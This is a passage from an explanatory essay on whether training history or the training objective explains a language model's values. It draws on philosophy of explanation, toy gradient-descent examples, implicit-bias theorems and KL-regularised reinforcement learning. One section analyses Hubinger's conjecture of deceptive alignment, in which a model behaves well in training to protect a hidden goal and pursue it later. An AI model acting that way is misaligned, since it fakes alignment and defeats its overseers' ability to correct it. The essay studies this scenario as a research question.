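| How to predict the result | Follow the order in which the model learns things | Compare possible finished models, for example by simplicity |

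Suppose early circuit A makes it easier to learn a circuit that underlies honesty, early circuit B makes it easier to learn one that underlies deception, and a model can't have both the honesty circuit and the deception circuit. A small early change that favours A could then determine which of those two the finished model has. But if a later circuit replaces them both, the early change makes no difference in the end.

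Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth, and they only conjecture that the properties in the table go together. A reader replied with a small demonstration of high path dependence, using a network of 500 neurons per layer and toy data. Training with and without a penalty on large weights produced different boundaries between the two classes of data. When the reader applied the penalty for about 100 steps and then removed it, the network settled on a third boundary, which lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. The final objective was the same as in the run that never had a penalty, so the difference came from those early steps. This is only one toy network, but it refutes the idea that the final objective always determines the result.

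Hubinger applies the contrast to goals in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He is concerned about a model that behaves well in training only to protect some other goal. In his high path dependence scenario, a model first acquires a rough substitute for what its developers want, such as collecting gold coins in the current task. It then learns enough about the world to understand that it is in training. At that point, training might replace the coin goal with the developers' real aim, or it might extend the coin goal to all future time. In the second case, the model would behave well in order to keep the coin goal and pursue it later. Hubinger thinks this second change is easier to make. After it, the model would score well whatever its goal was, so training would no longer correct the goal.

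If this is right, the finished model still has whatever goal it happened to be pursuing when it came to understand its training. Another run with the same reward might produce a model that had a different goal but behaved just as well in training. The models' similar behavior would then be a poor guide to their goals, and only their training histories could explain why those goals differed.

If path dependence is low, the path training takes has little effect on the result, so Hubinger compares the finished models instead. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, which makes it more likely if training favours simple models. But it also has to do extra reasoning about how to behave, which makes it less likely if training favours fast ones. He concludes that deception is again the more likely result, so he makes the same prediction whether path dependence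 is high or low, and only the explanation changes.

Both stories are conjectures about future systems. One reader objected that extending a goal into the distant future may not be a simple change. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), notes that arguments about the route training takes assume that the order in which it builds things has a lasting influence. If training eventually reaches whichever kind of model it most favours, the order doesn't matter. Hubinger himself agreed with a commenter that path dependence probably varies between training processes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that history *always* matters. He suggested treating path dependence as something developers could choose to increase or reduce.

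### Understanding a model through its development

Naomi Saphra makes a broader case in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), which criticises the habit of examining only the finished model. She researches interpretability, the study of how models work internally. For centuries, she writes, Europeans thought a bird that found a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to be the host. The bird fed the cuckoo chick devotedly, which fitted this belief. Only an account of how cuckoos evolved shows that the bird is being tricked.

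Some features of a finished network may be like the human tailbone, left over from an earlier stage and no longer doing their original job. Others may be side effects of training that never did anything. A researcher who finds a feature that seems to represent honesty might therefore mistake a remnant for the source of the model's candour.

Saphra gives an example from her own work, in which her team trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds. The resulting models fell into distinct clusters, which handled new cases differently. She suspected that the runs had become trapped in separate basins, regions of possible weights that models tend not to leave with further training. But one cluster might have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other. The team couldn't tell which explanation was right from the finished models, so they looked at checkpoints, the weights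 saved during training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, as Saphra had suspected, though some others moved to the better cluster.

Two models that disagree may be developing toward different values, or one may just be further along toward the same values. Only the history of their development can distinguish these cases, so that history matters for any claim about convergence.

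Saphra also put the point more strongly when she told Quanta Magazine (2025) that without understanding a model's origins, "you don't understand why anything works". She is more careful in her essay, where she accepts that a researcher can make some simple claims from a finished model alone, just as people knew that eyes see long before Darwin. She adds that establishing a cause takes an intervention, because watching training isn't enough. Her examples make a good case for checking a model's history before explaining how it works, but they don't show that every detail of the history belongs in the explanation.

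### What a goal is for

The arguments so far concern how a model came to have its values. A more radical argument is that history is part of what makes something a goal. It comes from philosophers of biology, above all Ruth Millikan, who developed it in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984).

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Millikan's explanation is that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they thumped. Philosophers call this account etiological because it appeals to origins. A diseased heart that can't pump counts as defective because pumping is still its function. Millikan extends the account to beliefs and desires, so what a mental state is for depends on what past selection favoured it for doing.

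Training resembles selection in that it strengthens whatever raises the reward. Suppose one developer rewards candid replies and another rewards short ones, and in the second developer's data the short replies happen to be the candid ones. Suppose also that the two runs end, by coincidence, with identical weights, so no test of the finished models could tell them apart. On the etiological account, the models could still have different goals, because training built the relevant circuit for candour in one and for brevity in the other.

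The best-known test of such theories is a thought experiment Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by pure chance, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it would have no thoughts and would mean nothing by its words, because it had no past contact with the things they name. Millikan had already accepted that, on her theory, an accidental double would have no beliefs or hopes. Many philosophers find this so implausible that they count it against the theory.

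A swamp model is easier to imagine than Swampman. A faulty machine fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained model exactly. Nobody trained the swamp model, so on the etiological account no part of it has a function, and it has no goals. Yet it would turn down the same requests and criticise the same business plans as the trained model.

If "values" means stable tendencies to choose some answers over others, the swamp model has the same values as the trained one, because it has the same tendencies. Knowing that one of them lacks proper functions doesn't help predict what either will do. The etiological account is more useful for telling a fault from a feature. If a model is candid in English but flatters people in Portuguese, its present behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has a value with an exception or is failing at what its training selected for.

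The swamp model still gives the historical view some support, because it has the same values as the trained model but a different explanation for them. The reward can explain why the trained model is candid, whereas the swamp model is candid by coincidence. Even the objective view therefore depends on one historical fact, that training on that objective took place, though this is far less than the whole sequence of batches and decisions.

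### Causes that make no difference

The main objection to the historical view is that an event can cause an outcome without making any difference to it. David Lewis, in *Causation* (1973), describes cases in which one event causes an effect and stops a second event from causing it. The first event is a cause, even though the effect would have happened without it.

In Jackson and Pettit's example of a cracked vessel, another molecule would have broken the glass if the first had missed. Similarly, one batch of text could make a model more candid when a later batch would have done the same. Training history produces every value of every trained model, so saying that history produced a particular value doesn't show which parts of that history explain it.

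Defenders of the historical view can reply that explaining an event means giving information about its causes, as Lewis held in later work. On that view, the first batch belongs in the explanation even though it had a backup. But the reward is also a cause, so an explanation that mentions only the reward and leaves out the history is legitimate too.

People who think training history always matters can also describe the outcome in more detail, since a different batch of training data might have changed the model's tone even if it didn't change its candour. But this defends their claim only by changing what needs explaining, from the model's preference for candour to the exact form that preference takes.

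A better defence is that a difference can stay hidden until conditions change. Lenski's populations had similar fitness in their usual broth but differed on other foods. Similarly, two models that have agreed on every test so far might disagree in an untried setting because of something that happened early in one model's training. This is a good reason not to assume that history is irrelevant, but experiments still have to determine whether it matters in a given case.

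Blount's replays showed that history mattered to how the bacteria evolved to use citrate, since restarting evolution from before and after the crucial mutations gave different results. By the same standard, most of the history isn't needed to explain the bacteria's faster growth, because all twelve populations evolved it by different routes.

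## The case that it depends on the question asked

According to the third view, whether training history is relevant to a model's values depends on which fact about those values needs explaining and which other factors stay fixed. The view generalises from cases like Lenski's bacteria, where explaining why one flask turned cloudy takes a long history, but explaining why the bacteria in that flask grow faster than their ancestor takes almost none.

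### Two explanations of one wing

The philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguished two kinds of explanation that match the two sides of the dispute. An actual-sequence explanation, the kind Gould wanted, traces the chain of events that led to an outcome. A robust-process explanation shows that the outcome would probably have occurred even if the chain had been different, so it is much the same as Sober's equilibrium explanation. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, trace the distinction to Jackson and Pettit's paper on the cracked vessel.

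Brigandt, in *Different Types of Explanation across Biological Fields*, describes both an actual-sequence and a robust-process explanation of the chicken's forelimb. In the actual sequence, fish fins lost their rays and became limbs, digits appeared, five digits became three, and feathers replaced scales. The robust-process explanation is that natural selection favoured a forelimb with those three digits, so the others would have been lost in one order or another. We can't infer from the order of loss whether a three-digit wing was likely to evolve anyway, or work out that order from the fact that selection favoured three digits. Sterelny defends this pluralist view, on which both explanations can be right about the same wing.

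Crocodiles show how a small change in the question can change which kind of explanation is needed. The temperature of the eggs influences how many of the young are male. But each animal develops reliably as one sex or the other, because feedback between molecular signals keeps it on the course it has started. So a robust process explains why a given crocodile is male or female rather than something in between, while its early history explains why it is male rather than female. Similarly, training might reliably give a model a firm policy on some awkward question, while the random seed determines which policy.

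Sterelny later applied the idea to human history. One of his examples, as Ereshefsky and Turner report, is Peter Turchin's theory that all empires go through cycles of chronic instability. No particular ruler's decisions matter much to that outcome, because large populations and their institutions constrain what rulers decide. AI training fits this pattern only in part. No individual decides the order in which a billion sentences adjust the weights, so the effects of that order might well average out. But a few people choose the reward and decide when to stop training, and other people might have chosen differently.

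Robustness also comes in degrees. Eric Desjardins, whose account Ereshefsky and Turner discuss, holds that history matters to an outcome when changing the earlier conditions changes the outcome's probability. If an outcome needs two steps in a row, each with a probability of 0.5, its probability is 0.25. If the first step's probability had been 0.2, the outcome's would have been 0.1. An outcome can therefore be very likely and still depend on history. Suppose that reordering the data lowers the chance of a candid model from 0.99 to 0.97. The order then matters, as a defender of the historical view can say, but only slightly, as a defender of the objective view can reply.

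### Irrelevant once something else is fixed

Conditional irrelevance, the idea that let Fisher leave out the founders' genes, has an exact definition. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, states it in terms of interventions, which are ideal experiments that change one variable without affecting the outcome by any other route. Let $E$ be the outcome to be explained, and let $X$ and $Y$ be two sets of variables. Then $Y$ is irrelevant to $E$ conditional on $X$ if all of the following hold:

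- some interventions on $X$ change $E$;
- some interventions on $Y$ change $E$;
- once $X$ has a fixed value, no intervention on $Y$ that is consistent with that value changes $E$.

One of Woodward's examples is a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. $E$ is whether the pigeon pecks, $X$ is whether the target is red, and $Y$ is its exact shade. Considered on its own, the shade matters, since changing it from scarlet to blue stops the pecking. But as long as the target stays red, changing its shade, say from scarlet to maroon, makes no difference. Someone who wants to know why the pigeon pecked can cite the redness and ignore the shade.

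Irrelevance is always relative to a particular outcome. If the pigeon pecks faster at brighter shades, the shade is still conditionally irrelevant to whether it pecks, but it affects how fast.

The closest parallel in training is the make-up of a data set. Suppose 80 per cent of the demonstrations are candid. Swapping one candid demonstration for another keeps that percentage the same, and may make no difference to whether the finished model prefers candour. Individual demonstrations still matter, because replacing candid ones with flattering ones changes the percentage and might change the model.

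Seeds fit the definition less well than shades do, because fixing the pigeon's target as red rules out some shades, while fixing the objective doesn't rule out any seed. If changing the seed made no difference under any objective, the seed would fail the definition's middle clause, because it would be irrelevant unconditionally. In a footnote, Woodward considers dropping that clause, but he keeps it because he is interested in factors that do matter until another factor is fixed. The looser version is enough for seeds, because changing the seed makes no difference once the objective is fixed.

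Holding a model's weights fixed rules out the objective as an explanation along with the rest of the training history. Once the weights are fixed, neither makes any further difference to how the model answers a prompt, which is why the swamp model behaves like the trained one. This can't help anyone who wants the objective to explain the model's values.

Conditional irrelevance is also stricter than multiple realizability, the idea behind Putnam's peg. Multiple realizability requires only that *some* different arrangements lead to the same result, while conditional irrelevance requires that *every* variation consistent with the fixed factor lead to it. Ten seeds that all lead to an honest model establish multiple realizability but are fairly thin evidence for conditional irrelevance. If a quarter of all seeds led to flattery, ten honest runs in a row would still happen with probability $0.75^{10}$,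 or about one time in eighteen.

Woodward accepts that complete irrelevance may be uncommon. The temperature, pressure and volume of a gas make the positions and speeds of its molecules irrelevant to its large-scale behaviour for almost all arrangements, but a few unusual ones would behave differently. He thinks "almost all" is usually good enough to leave the molecules out of the explanation. He quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who point out that if such details could not be left out, nobody could model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks.

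### When only some details drop out

In *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, Robertson (2021) builds on Woodward's definition to explain a puzzle about the sciences. The discovery of quantum mechanics transformed physics and left ecology almost untouched. Yet if matter weren't quantum, atoms would be unstable and there would be no animals for ecologists to study. Quantum physics therefore seems both relevant and irrelevant to ecology.

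Robertson answers that independence from lower-level detail can be partial. Philosophers tend to assume that a higher-level science is either fully independent of physics or only appears to be. She compares a higher-level science to a self-governing region, which runs many of its own affairs but may still rely on the national government for money or trade agreements. Once the higher-level facts are fixed, some lower-level details make no further difference, but others still do. Woodward makes a similar point about economics. Economists can leave neurobiology out of their models of people's choices to the extent that the models work without it, even though those models would be false if human brains were structured differently enough.

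Applied to training, this replaces a single yes-or-no question with several narrower ones. For a given reward and base model, the order of the batches might be irrelevant to whether a model is candid, while the order of the stages matters. The choice of chip might be irrelevant to candour but still affect the wording of individual replies. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### A right to leave things out

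None of this shows that leaving out irrelevant details makes an explanation better. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that Woodward's approach can't show this.

She criticises Woodward's earlier requirement that a cause be "proportional" to its effect, meaning just specific enough to produce it. Every change in the cause should go with a change in the effect. For a pigeon that pecks at any red target, he thought this favoured "the target was red" over "the target was scarlet", because changing scarlet to another red doesn't change whether it pecks. But the result depends on the alternative to scarlet. If the only options are scarlet and cyan, a greenish blue, the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not cyan, so "the target was scarlet" also meets the requirement and red is no longer favoured.

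Franklin-Hall objects that the obvious repair, requiring the cause to cover every way the effect could come about, goes too far. The pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with electricity. The best explanation of its pecking would then be that the target was red *or* someone fed the pigeon *or* tickled it, and so on, which hardly conveys what happened. By the same rule, an ecologist couldn't explain a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes, but would have to cite a long list of possible causes that also included floods, hunters and rabbit influenza.

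Another repair she considers is to favour causes that keep working when background conditions change. We can defeat this by building the background conditions into the cause. For example, we could say that the pigeon pecked because it was in one of the complete circumstances in which it pecks, which holds under any background conditions but explains almost nothing.

Both tricks have counterparts in training. The claim "The model is honest because of objective A with seed 7, rather than objective B with seed 12" passes the same test as the scarlet and cyan example, even if the seeds had no effect. Defining the objective so broadly that it includes the whole training history builds all the background conditions into the cause.

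In his reply, Woodward concedes that his earlier formulation was inadequate. He now argues that people should prefer, among the explanations they can actually produce, those that show more fully what the outcome depends on. The scarlet-or-cyan explanation is worse by this standard because it gives no information about maroon or green. The lumped explanation is worse because it merges causes that can vary separately. A blindfold would stop the pigeon responding to red but not to tickling, and a single merged cause can't represent that difference.

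The words "can actually produce" matter here. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman remarked that he didn't understand why superconductivity happens, although he had helped to create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Woodward takes this to show that an explanation has to display a pattern of dependence, and that knowing the result could be derived in principle isn't enough. An exact replay of a training run, which the OPEN-1B software allows, isn't enough either, because it doesn't by itself show which steps the model's candour depends on.

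Woodward also retreats to a weaker claim, that the higher-level explanation is "no worse" than the detailed one when the details are conditionally irrelevant, and he sees no reason to demand more. Franklin-Hall's main charge, that his criteria can't make higher-level explanations superior, therefore largely stands, but it matters less than it first seemed. If the seed makes no difference, an explanation of a model's honesty by its objective can leave the seed out, and including it would be unnecessary but not mistaken. A detail that does make a difference can't be left out on these grounds. Woodward thinks it plausible, for example, that facts about the brain make a difference to behaviour even after the psychological facts are taken into account. If so, an explanation that used both would be better than a purely psychological one.

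### One set of runs, two answers

An example with invented figures shows how the same training runs can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a developer trains four models, one for each combination of two objectives and two random seeds. The developer then measures how often each model replies honestly to familiar prompts, which resemble those used in training, and to unfamiliar prompts, which do not.

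| Prompts | Objective | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Familiar | B | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Unfamiliar | A | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar | B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

One way to measure how much the objective matters is to calculate its share of the variance. On familiar prompts, the average of all four rates is 0.66. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances from that average:

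$$0.24^2 + 0.26^2 + (-0.26)^2 + (-0.24)^2 = 0.2504.$$

To find the part that goes with the objective, replace each rate with the average for its objective. Every model is then 0.25 away from 0.66, which gives

$$4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25.$$

The objective's share is 0.25/0.2504, or 99.8 per cent.

On unfamiliar prompts, the overall average is 0.50. The total variation is

$$0.35^2 + (-0.15)^2 + 0.10^2 + (-0.30)^2 = 0.245,$$

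and the averages for the two objectives are each 0.10 from 0.50, so the part that goes with the objective is $4 \times 0.10^2 = 0.04$. Its share is 0.04/0.245, or about 16 per cent. The averages for the two seeds are 0.725 and 0.275. The same calculation gives the seed $4 \times 0.225^2 = 0.2025$, or about 83 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent comes from the two factors in combination.

A developer who tested only the familiar prompts would conclude that the seed was practically irrelevant to honesty, and would be right about honesty on those prompts. The four models and their histories were the same in both tests.

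The objective still has an effect, despite the 16 per cent. With either seed, objective A produces a more honest model than objective B, by 0.25 with seed 1 and by 0.15 with seed 2. The model trained on objective A with seed 1 is honest on 85 per cent of unfamiliar prompts. The objective explains why its rate is 0.85 rather than 0.60, since objective B produced 0.60 with the same seed. The seed explains why the rate is 0.85 rather than 0.35, which is what objective A produced with seed 2.

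A variance share also depends on which objectives and histories are compared. Suppose the developer had replaced objective B with a slight variant of objective A that gave 0.88 and 0.90 on familiar prompts. The two objectives would then average 0.91 and 0.89, and the objective's share would be 0.0004/0.0008, or 50 per cent, even though the models trained on objective A would be the same. So a high share for the objective can simply mean that the developer compared very different objectives and very similar histories.

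### Chance and choice

Even if every seed in a large sample led to the same value, someone might still have been able to change the result. The discussion under Hebbar and Hubinger's forum post on path dependence centered on this distinction.

The reader who had trained the small network with a temporary penalty then made a more general argument about a hypothetical training process with an attractor, a state towards which runs tend to move, that captures all but one in a thousand trillion random starts. A developer who trained a thousand models a year would have to wait about a trillion years for an exception to occur by chance, but a simple deliberate change might produce one every time. The reader measured the change in bits, each representing a halving of the odds. Since $2^{50}$ is slightly more than a thousand trillion, the change has to supply about 50 bits, and the reader thought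 100 steps of training with the penalty could easily do that.

Another participant replied that they seemed to agree about the facts but not about what "path dependence" means. A deliberate push could very probably move a training run into a different attractor, but this participant wouldn't call that path dependence, because the path basically doesn't matter across the runs that the process normally produces.

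Even if random variation leaves the result unchanged, deliberate intervention might not, because random variation may almost never produce training histories that an intervention can produce easily. The reverse inference works only if the interventions include everything that chance can vary.

This matters because developers' choices are interventions. OpenAI chose its thumbs-up reward, and training with more seeds would not have shown what happened without it. Matching results across seeds are evidence that chance differences in training matter little, so they don't justify ignoring the developers' choices. They also don't rule out the effects of deliberate tampering, because an attacker who wants a model to flatter one particular company can make changes that chance is unlikely to produce.

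Another comment in the discussion suggested that training might have low path dependence for the loss, the number that training minimises, but moderate to high path dependence for specific behaviours. If so, separate runs could converge on a similar loss and still produce models with different values.

### When agreement is enough

The following five conditions are a synthesis of the arguments above, and none of the philosophers discussed here gives them as a list. Agreement among models justifies explaining a value by the objective alone if:

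1. The agreement covers the range of histories that the question is about. Agreement across seeds, for instance, is no evidence about a different base model, order of stages or stopping point.
2. The runs are independent. If they share a base model or a set of demonstrations, they may agree because of what they share, and ten such runs may be little better as evidence than one.
3. The description of the outcome is as fine as the question. Agreement that several models prefer candour doesn't explain why one of them is so blunt about it.
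4. The agreement holds on new inputs and under intervention. The four invented models fail on new inputs, and a process with a huge attractor may still fail under a deliberate push.
5. The specification of the objective doesn't have the history built into it. Otherwise the objective explains everything in the way that "one of the circumstances in which it pecks" explains the pigeon.

The last condition poses a problem in reinforcement learning, because the usual objective includes a reference model, which is part of the training history. That objective can still explain a value, but only for questions about histories that share the same reference model.

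Fisher's account of the sex ratio is a good test because nearly everyone accepts it as an explanation that can ignore history. It can explain why a population has equal numbers of males and females rather than four females for every male. The argument applies whatever the founders' sex ratio, as long as both sexes are present and parents differ in their inherited tendency to have sons. It therefore covers the histories at issue, though not a history in which mating stopped being random. The outcome it predicts is also specific enough to answer the question. A question about why the settlers' goats were evenly split when they arrived would need a different explanation.

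Fisher's argument also holds under intervention. If someone added enough animals with genes for having daughters to make the population 80 per cent female, selection would bring the ratio back to even. In the long run, the ratio depends on the relative effort of raising sons and daughters, which Fisher cites, and not on which animals the population started with.

He doesn't mention any particular founders in his conditions either. The requirement of inherited variation comes closest to involving history, because a population whose founders all had the same genes would not change until mutations introduced some variation.

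Surprisingly, Fisher hardly needs independence. He derived the even sex ratio, so counting populations that have it adds little support. A biologist who had no derivation, and had only noticed that two neighbouring populations both had even ratios, would need to check that animals weren't moving between them. So whether training runs are independent matters most when their agreement is the only evidence.

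The argument for ignoring training history is much weaker for the two honest models from the opening case than for Fisher's populations. The models have been shown to agree only across a change of seed, and the hundreds of tests on which they agree are all similar. There is also no derivation showing that they had to agree, unless the mathematics of training can show that a run's outcome doesn't depend on its starting point.

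## Does training forget its starting point?

Some training processes provably end in the same place wherever they start, but the proofs cover models far simpler than a language model. Picturing training as a ball rolling downhill helps explain how larger models can end in different places depending on where they start.

### Bowls and valleys

A model's weights determine its loss, so we can treat the loss as the height of a landscape and the weights as a position in it. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly measures the slope at the current position and takes a small step downhill.

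The simplest loss landscape is a single bowl. If a model has one weight $w$ and the loss is $(w-1)^2$, training leads to $w = 1$ from every starting point. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, and the set of starting points that lead to it is its basin. Here the basin includes every starting point, so nobody could work out from the final weight where the run began.

The loss $(w^2-1)^2$ has minima at $-1$ and $1$, with a ridge between them at 0. A ball released at 0.01 rolls to 1, while a ball released at $-0.01$ rolls to $-1$. Most information about the start is lost, since 0.01 and 0.9 both lead to 1, but where the ball ends still depends on which side of the ridge it started. The effect of a push also depends on when it happens. Pushing the ball 0.02 to the left changes where it ends if it is still at 0.01, but not if it has already rolled to 0.5.

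In a valley with a flat floor, a ball rolls down the side and stops where it reaches the floor, so a ball released further along the valley stops further along. The whole floor is the attractor, and nothing pulls the ball towards one particular point on it.

The starting point has no effect on where training ends only if the loss surface is a single bowl, with one lowest point. In a valley, many settings of the weights are equally good, and the one training reaches can depend on where it started. This is a particular concern for large networks, which often have many more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many settings can fit it equally well.

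### Two weights and one example

Suppose a model has two weights and responds to an input $(x_1, x_2)$ with the number $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its training data consists of one example, in which the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. The loss is the squared error,

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2.$$

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example perfectly, and these pairs form the floor of a valley in the loss. The slope is $2(w_1 + w_2 - 2)$ for both weights, so every training step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays at its starting value.

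With steps of one tenth of the slope, a run that starts at (0, 0) goes to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.64, 0.64), and ends at (1, 1). A run that starts at (1, 0) goes to (1.2, 0.2), then (1.32, 0.32), and ends at (1.5, 0.5). Both finished models output 2 on the training input. On the new input (1, −1), the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, because the output there is the difference between the weights, which training never changed. More training wouldn't change this, since the slope is zero at both endpoints. The models therefore fail one of the five conditions for ignoring training history, which is that they agree on new inputs.

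Developers often add a small penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the loss becomes

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2 + 0.1\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

The valley floor now slopes gently towards a single lowest point, so both runs end at about (0.95, 0.95) and answer 0 on the new input. The slope also makes the fit slightly worse, since both runs now answer about 1.9 on the training input instead of 2.

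The model fits the data long before the penalty erases the effect of the starting weights. Ten steps after starting at (1, 0), the model's answer on the training input is within 0.01 of its final value, but 82 per cent of the original difference between the weights remains. After 100 steps, 13 per cent remains, and the difference falls below 1 per cent only after 228 steps. A developer who stopped training as soon as the fit looked good would have a model that still depended heavily on its starting weights.

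### A theorem for linear classifiers

With a different loss, gradient descent can erase the start without any penalty. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes according to whether a weighted sum is positive or negative. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights puts every training example in the right class.
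- The loss is smooth and keeps falling towards zero, at an exponential rate, as the weighted sum moves further to the correct side. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-u})$, does this.
- Training uses plain gradient descent with a fixed and sufficiently small step size.

Then, from any starting point, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t).$$

The vector $\hat{w}$ depends only on the data and gives the boundary with the widest possible gap to the nearest training examples. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$, if it grows at all, so the direction of the weights approaches that of $\hat{w}$. For a linear classifier, the direction determines every classification, because doubling all the weights doesn't change whether the weighted sum is positive.

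The proof depends on the fact that once the classifier gets every example right, larger weights can always reduce the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. As they grow, examples far from the boundary contribute exponentially less to the slope of the loss, until only the nearest examples have any real influence on the direction of growth. The starting weights become a negligible part of the total.

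This happens very slowly. The natural logarithm is about 6.9 for 1,000 and 13.8 for 1,000,000, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the relative size of a fixed remainder, while the loss falls about a thousandfold.

The two-weight model behaves differently because squared error reaches zero at finite weights. Training stops there, while the starting weights still make up a large part of the final weights. Soudry and colleagues point out this contrast. Whether training erases the starting point can therefore depend on the loss function, even when two losses reward the same answers.

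The theorem is hard to apply to large networks for several reasons. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that the model in the theorem is equivalent to a network with one neuron and no activation function, the component that lets a network represent more than a weighted sum. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Savarese and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth, but also showed that it fails for losses that approach zero too slowly.

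Soudry and colleagues proved only a special case for networks with activation functions. Their proof assumes that only one layer is trained while the others stay fixed, that the loss goes to zero, and that after some point no neuron switches on or off for any training example. Even then, the final direction depends on the fixed layers and on which neurons are on, and both can depend on the starting weights.

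The choice of optimiser also matters. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam classified every example correctly but had not reached the widest-gap direction after two million passes through the data. They also cite later work finding that the final direction of AdaGrad, a similar method, can depend on the starting point and the step size.

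Finally, ordinary text isn't separable. "The weather today is" can continue in many ways, so no weights can predict the next word with certainty every time. The theorem shows that the starting point is irrelevant for some kinds of training, and its proof explains why, much as Fisher's argument does for sex ratios. It doesn't show that this is true of pretraining a language model.

### Staying close to a reference model

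Reinforcement learning usually maximises a reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best possible solution to this problem. For a prompt $x$, it assigns each reply $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

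where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see where this comes from, consider moving a little probability from one reply to another. At the optimum, no such move can help, which requires

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

to be the same for every reply. Solving for $\pi^*$ gives the formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the objective is strictly concave, so it is like a single bowl turned upside down, with one highest point. A run's starting weights don't appear in the formula, and neither does its seed.

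Suppose a candid reply gets a reward of 1, a flattering one gets 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The formula then multiplies the odds of candour by $e$, or about 2.7. If the reference model is candid 10 per cent of the time, the optimal model is candid 23 per cent of the time. If the reference model is candid half the time, the optimal model is candid 73 per cent of the time. The same reward therefore leads to a model that usually flatters from the first starting point and one that is usually candid from the second.

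When $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and both optima are candid more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This result for a weak penalty supports the view that the reward alone explains the preference, at least for these two reference models. But if a reference model were candid only once in a million replies, the optimum with the same penalty would be candid only about 2 per cent of the time.

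The reference model also determines the relative probability of replies that earn the same reward. Suppose a blunt reply and a gentle one are equally candid and earn the same reward. If the reference model is four times as likely to give the blunt reply, the optimal policy is too, whatever the value of $\beta$. The model's bluntness therefore comes from earlier training, even though the reward explains its candor.

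The two-weight example can show the same effect. If the penalty is on distance from (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), every run ends at about (1.48, 0.48) and outputs 1 on the new input. The result no longer depends on where the run started, but it does depend on the point from which the penalty is measured.

In practice, that point is a model produced by earlier training. In the usual procedure described by Rafailov and colleagues, this model also writes the pairs of answers that people compare, and developers often build the reward model from it. Earlier training can therefore affect both the reward and the penalty.

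Experiments suggest that a strong penalty can preserve much of the reference model, for better or worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports on a model with 500 million weights trained at six values of $\beta$. On a planning task, the strongest penalty kept solution variety at 0.93, close to the initial model's 0.91. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty reduced the chance of at least one success in eight attempts to 21 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a method that rehearses correct solutions found during training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for such losses: the penalty limits how much a model can improve where the base model gave a valid answer little probability.

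Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't necessarily remove the influence of earlier training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success and applying no such penalty. The model still stayed closer to the original than it did with supervised fine-tuning at similar accuracy. They argue that this is because reinforcement learning works only with replies the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards any set of answers.

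Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small test that resembles the valley. A network classified handwritten digits, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy and shifted the network's original answers less than training on one arbitrary set of correct labels did. Similarly, gradient descent from (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5), the nearest point on the valley floor. They proved their result only for a simplified setting and didn't study values. If the result extends to values, preferences that a new reward doesn't target will tend to come from the base model.

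### When the starting scale stops mattering

A formula for the best possible model doesn't show how close a real training run gets to that model. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how long one feature of the starting weights continues to affect a trained network. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

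They varied the scale of the random starting weights, using 25 values from 0.1 to 2.5. They combined these with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, making 6,250 runs in the main experiment. For each training recipe, they averaged test accuracy over the seeds at each scale, then subtracted the lowest average from the highest. This spread is zero if the starting scale has no effect on average accuracy.

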